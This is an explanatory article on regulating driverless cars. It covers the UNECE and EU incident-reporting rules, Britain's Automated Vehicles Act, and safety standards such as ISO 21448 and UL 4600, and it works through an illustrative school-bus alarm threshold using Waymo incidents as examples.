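The UNECE forum voted for a regulation on automated driving systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). In a formal notice dated 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries in the underlying agreement six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the text will become Regulation No. 185, which cannot take effect before late January 2027. Objections from that many countries seem unlikely, since the EU and Britain, among others, welcomed the draft in March.

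The regulation relies more on safety cases, audits of safety management and in-service monitoring than on tests with fixed pass marks. A Japanese official who co-chaired the drafting group described it this way in a session report reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), part of a website that tracks UN vehicle rules. This is sensible for an open-ended problem, because a manufacturer can't prepare for a safety case simply by practising a published list of manoeuvres. But the authority then has to judge an argument instead of checking a test result.

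Manufacturers will have to report critical and significant occurrences, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* explains. The draft also has a paragraph on the powers of approval authorities, including the power to act on these reports. In January, Switzerland asked whether that paragraph also covered authorities that only accept another country's approval, and Britain's representative answered that it covered only the authority that granted the approval.

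Under that paragraph, if a car approved in one country keeps failing in another, the authority that sees the failures would have to persuade the authority that can act on them. Austin's school district was in a similar position with Waymo, since it had the evidence but could only ask the company to stop.

Countries that don't use type approval, including the United States, have a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), each country that signed the relevant agreement is expected to start the process of adopting some or all of such a text, but can decline if it explains why. The UN vote therefore doesn't oblige American companies to do anything new.

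### What manufacturers must report in the EU

The EU's own rules, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), cover driverless vehicles that stay within a predefined area, run between fixed points or park themselves. Manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 vehicles of each type a year. At that rate, a company would need three years to register a fleet the size of Waymo's if all the cars were of one type. In March, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible, but only for automated parking, and did not change the reporting duties. In *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Inside Global Tech expects the EU to add the UN regulation to its approval rules soon after the UN process ends.

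The reporting duties have three deadlines:

| Deadline | What the manufacturer reports | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Without delay | A collision with the system engaged in which somebody needs medical assistance, an airbag deploys or damage exceeds a threshold | Approval authorities, market surveillance authorities (which check vehicles already on sale) and the European Commission |
| One month | Other problems that need a remedy: driving outside the ODD, failing to reach a minimal risk condition, or changing the system to fix a significant new safety issue | The same bodies |
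| Every year | All of the above, plus misuse, tampering, maintenance, communication and cybersecurity problems, and remote operators' involvement in major failures | The authority that granted the approval, which shares it with the others |

In the yearly report required by the EU, the manufacturer must also show that the system still performs as it did in the assessment before launch, and explain how it has dealt with any significant new problem. The US crash-reporting order, which collects reports of individual crashes, has no equivalent requirement.

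Under Regulation 2018/858, the EU's general law on vehicle approval, authorities can demand corrective measures, restrict or ban vehicles that present a serious risk, and withdraw an approval. National governments also keep the right to regulate how driverless vehicles operate on their roads, so a country could stop a driverless taxi service without changing the car's approval.

Applying these deadlines to American incidents gives a rough idea of what they would catch. The categories are open to interpretation, so the table shows only the most likely reading:

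| Incident | Probable EU category | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise car drags a pedestrian | Collision with an injury | Without delay |
| Waymo car hits a child in Santa Monica | Collision with an injury, if she needed medical assistance | Without delay, if so |
| Waymo cars pass stopped school buses | Change to fix a significant new safety issue | One month |
| Waymo cars enter closed freeway lanes | Driving outside the ODD, if the ODD excludes closed lanes | One month, if so |
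| Waymo cars stall in the San Francisco blackout | Remote operators' involvement, if the company counts it as a major failure | One year |

The EU rules cover dangerous driving that ends without a crash better than the US order does, because they require manufacturers to report some of it. They might not have been much faster, though. If the month allowed for reporting had started when Waymo began sending out its school-bus fix, a European report would have arrived only about five days before the US recall.

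The US order was stricter than the EU rules for the Santa Monica collision, because its five-day deadline covers any pedestrian struck. Under the EU definition, someone must first decide whether a minor injury needed medical assistance.

Manufacturers write their own ODDs, and the reporting rules give them a reason to include closed lanes. If a company excludes closed lanes, it has to report an entry into one within a month, but if it includes them, the same entry may count only as poor driving, which the company can leave until its yearly report. However, the company must show before approval that the car can handle everything in its ODD, which is a reason to keep the ODD narrow.

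### Britain's unfinished rules

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act became law in May 2024, but most of its system for approving and monitoring cars isn't operating yet. CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* gives the second half of 2027 as the expected date for full implementation.

Under the Act, a company is responsible for how each authorised car drives, and a licensed operator oversees journeys with nobody in charge on board. The transport secretary will be able to change, suspend or withdraw a car's authorisation, and must publish a yearly report on how authorised cars perform. Independent inspectors will investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify information about a car's safety.

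The Act leaves the practical details of reporting, including deadlines, to later regulations. Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* listed data retention, disclosure and enforcement among the subjects the government still had to consult on. After further changes in July 2026, Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* said much of the Act still depended on secondary legislation.

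The UK government consulted from 17 June to 9 September 2026 on ten draft safety principles, which aim for cars at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Ministers will use the principles to decide whether to authorise a car, and may also use them to monitor it later, according to the government's *Automated vehicles*. Careful and competent drivers are a higher standard than the average driver, because the average includes people who drive drunk or distracted. They are also harder to measure against, because nobody keeps separate crash statistics for them.

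The Act's permits for automated passenger services have been available since 15 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 (Commencement No. 2) Regulations 2026* (2026). British passengers could therefore ride in driverless taxis before the full monitoring system exists, although a permit can carry its own conditions.

### Technical standards for the unknown

The laws leave much of the detail to technical standards. ISO 26262, the main standard for vehicle electronics, covers faults such as a broken sensor. ISO 21448 covers risks that arise without a fault, as when Waymo's cars passed school buses with all their equipment apparently working. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues, 2025) explains that these risks come from limits in what a system perceives, how it decides or what its designers specified.

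ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely:

| | The car is safe | The car is hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known to the developer | An ordinary red light | Closed freeway lanes, for Waymo after April 2026 |
| Unknown to the developer | A harmless oddity that nobody has tested | Autoware's roundabout fault before the simulator found it |

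The developer tries to reduce both known and unknown hazards. It can fix or exclude the known ones, but it has to search for the unknown ones, and it continues that search after release through monitoring.

A scenario can also move between groups without anybody noticing. Waymo presumably regarded stopped school buses as a known scenario that its cars mostly handled safely. After the August 2025 release, this known scenario contained a new, unknown hazard.

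ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, brings these standards together for cars at Levels 3 and 4. It also covers the period after release, when the developer has to monitor the cars, respond to incidents and control changes. Chen and colleagues point out that some established methods for building safety cases concentrate on the time before release, which makes this coverage useful. They favour having developers actively look for "defeaters", meaning evidence or arguments that would undermine a claim in the safety case.

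UL 4600, an American standard whose development Koopman led, provides a way to find defeaters on the road. It calls for developers to attach safety performance indicators to the claims in their safety case. Each indicator pairs a measurement with a threshold, and crossing the threshold means the claim is probably false. An ordinary performance figure, such as the number of miles between hard stops, may rise or fall without contradicting any claim in the safety case.

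### From a safety claim to an alarm

Here is how an indicator might work for school buses. All the numbers are invented.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim in the safety case | The cars illegally pass no more than one in every 20,000 stopped school buses they meet |
| Measurement | Illegal passes, from the cars' recordings and from cameras on buses |
| Expected count | At most two in 20 school days, if the fleet meets 2,000 stopped buses a day |
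| Alert | Six passes within 20 school days |
| Response | On the same day, the company keeps its cars off school-bus routes at the start and end of school, tells the regulator and starts looking for the cause. Normal service resumes when corrected software passes replays of all the failures |

The threshold is higher than the expected count because chance alone will sometimes produce three or four passes. If passes occur independently, the alarm works as follows:

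| True rate of illegal passes | Average count in 20 school days | Chance of an alert |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20,000 (the claimed limit) | 2 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 21% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 10 | 93% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 20 | Over 99.9% |

If an update makes the cars ten times worse than claimed, they will pass about one bus a day and set off the alarm in little more than a week. But if the rate only doubles, the alarm will probably not go off in any given period. A lower threshold would catch more doublings but also cause more false alarms. Even with a threshold of six, a fleet exactly at the limit has about a 14% chance of at least one false alarm in a school year of nine periods.

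The alarm also depends on somebody noticing each pass. Suppose the cars are ten times worse than claimed but fail to recognise four out of five buses they pass. Their own recordings will then show only about four of the 20 passes expected in 20 days, and the chance of an alert will fall from near certainty to 21%. The measurement therefore includes cameras on the buses. Waiting for six passes is also too slow for the worst events, so a single pass with a child in the road should start the same response.

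Agreeing on the response beforehand may be the most valuable part. With an indicator like this one, Waymo and Austin's school district would have decided in advance how many violations were too many, instead of arguing about it while the violations continued.

### Whether regulators can interpret the reports

European authorities receive the yearly data as averages per hour or per kilometre. These averages can reveal a gradual decline but can hide many problems in a single evening. Averaged over a year at 4 million miles a week, Waymo's 1,593 stops during the San Francisco blackout would come to only one per 130,000 miles, which looks unremarkable. The authority can request the underlying data, but it needs a reason to do so.

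Some of the definitions are also vague. The EU regulation's definition of a critical occurrence refers to damage above "a certain threshold" but gives no figure. Britain has submitted a list of faults in the new UN rules. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, they include a logically inconsistent definition of a critical occurrence and measurements with no stated units. Even drafting errors that look minor can matter, because an authority can't compare two companies' reports if the companies interpret a definition differently.

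The European Commission proposed larger changes in October 2026. It wants objective criteria for classifying occurrences, indicators that give warning before a crash, and recovery plans for failures that affect a whole fleet, which would be useful in a blackout. It also wants the rules to link monitoring findings explicitly to corrective action and a review of the approval. This suggests that those links are weak in the current text, which would be a serious gap in rules that make monitoring a condition of approval. The UN's working group has monitoring on its agenda again for the week of 7 December.

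Even a clear report may not reveal the cause of a failure. Japan has raised this concern about end-to-end systems, where investigators may be unable to see why the system made a decision or to reproduce the decision. An indicator would still work, because it counts what the car did, but the authority would find it harder to judge whether the manufacturer's fix had dealt with the cause.

### Whether thresholds catch new kinds of failure

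An indicator tests only a claim that somebody has thought to make. Nobody would have set a threshold for cars that drive off from a school bus because their software classifies them as blocking it. An indicator for a broad claim about passing school buses would still have detected that failure, so developers should write claims about dangerous outcomes rather than particular causes wherever they can.

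The European Commission has tested general indicators of danger on SHRP 2, a large set of recordings of American drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Between a random crash and a random stretch of normal driving, an indicator based on the distance to the vehicle ahead ranked the crash as more dangerous about 88% of the time, and time to collision did so about 83% of the time. These indicators need no list of scenarios, but they measure only how close a car is to hitting something. If nothing is in front of a car, they may rate it as safe even as it enters a closed lane or passes a school bus before a child steps out.

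Under the EU rules, a manufacturer that changes its system to fix a significant new safety issue must describe any scenario it hadn't anticipated. This is probably the most useful item on the list for rare situations, but it applies only after the manufacturer has found the problem and judged the risk unreasonable, so it doesn't cover failures the manufacturer overlooks.

A developer can also set a threshold for the number of dangerous events, of any kind, that no scenario in its safety case describes. If such events keep occurring at the same rate after many fixes, the claim that testing covered the important scenarios is doubtful, even if none of the events did harm. Somebody still has to notice the events, and the EU's definition of in-service monitoring helps a little because it includes data from sources other than the manufacturer, which could mean police records or cameras on buses.

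### Whether companies learn from one another

Sharing findings should help most with the rarest situations. Suppose five companies each drive 4 million miles a week, and a hazard occurs once every 500 million miles. A company working alone would take about 125 weeks, on average, to encounter it. If all five share their findings, one of them would encounter it after about 25 weeks on average, and the other four could test their software against it before their own cars encounter it.

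A lesson from one company's fault won't always apply to another company's cars. The school-bus fault came from a particular change to Waymo's software, so Waymo's fix would be useless to a rival. The scenario would still be worth sharing, because any company can check what its own cars do after waiting behind a school bus for a while.

Aviation has done something similar for decades. American pilots can report near misses in confidence to a system run by NASA, which removes the names and publishes the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots have less reason to fear telling it about their mistakes. A driverless car has no pilot to make the report, so the company would have to do it, and the company also has to consider its competitors and possible lawsuits.

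The UN's plans for sharing scenario information have become less ambitious. At a workshop in Paris in November 2025, officials moved from planning a shared scenario database to planning a tool for exchanging information, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Scenario-based assessments*. The original proposal for a working group covered knowledge from incident investigations (GlobalAutoRegs' *Exchange of Scenario-Relevant Information*). In September 2026 the UN instead set up a task force, with two years to suggest procedures. Its proposed terms of reference, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ESRI*, barred it from proposing a regulatory database or any binding rules.

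The European researchers Op den Camp and de Gelder describe a system that lets a developer search several separate scenario databases as if they were one, without forcing their owners to merge them. That removes a practical obstacle but gives companies no reason to contribute their most embarrassing failures. The EU's reporting rules don't give them a reason either. They require the authority that approved a car to pass the yearly report to other authorities and the Commission, but don't require anyone to inform other manufacturers.
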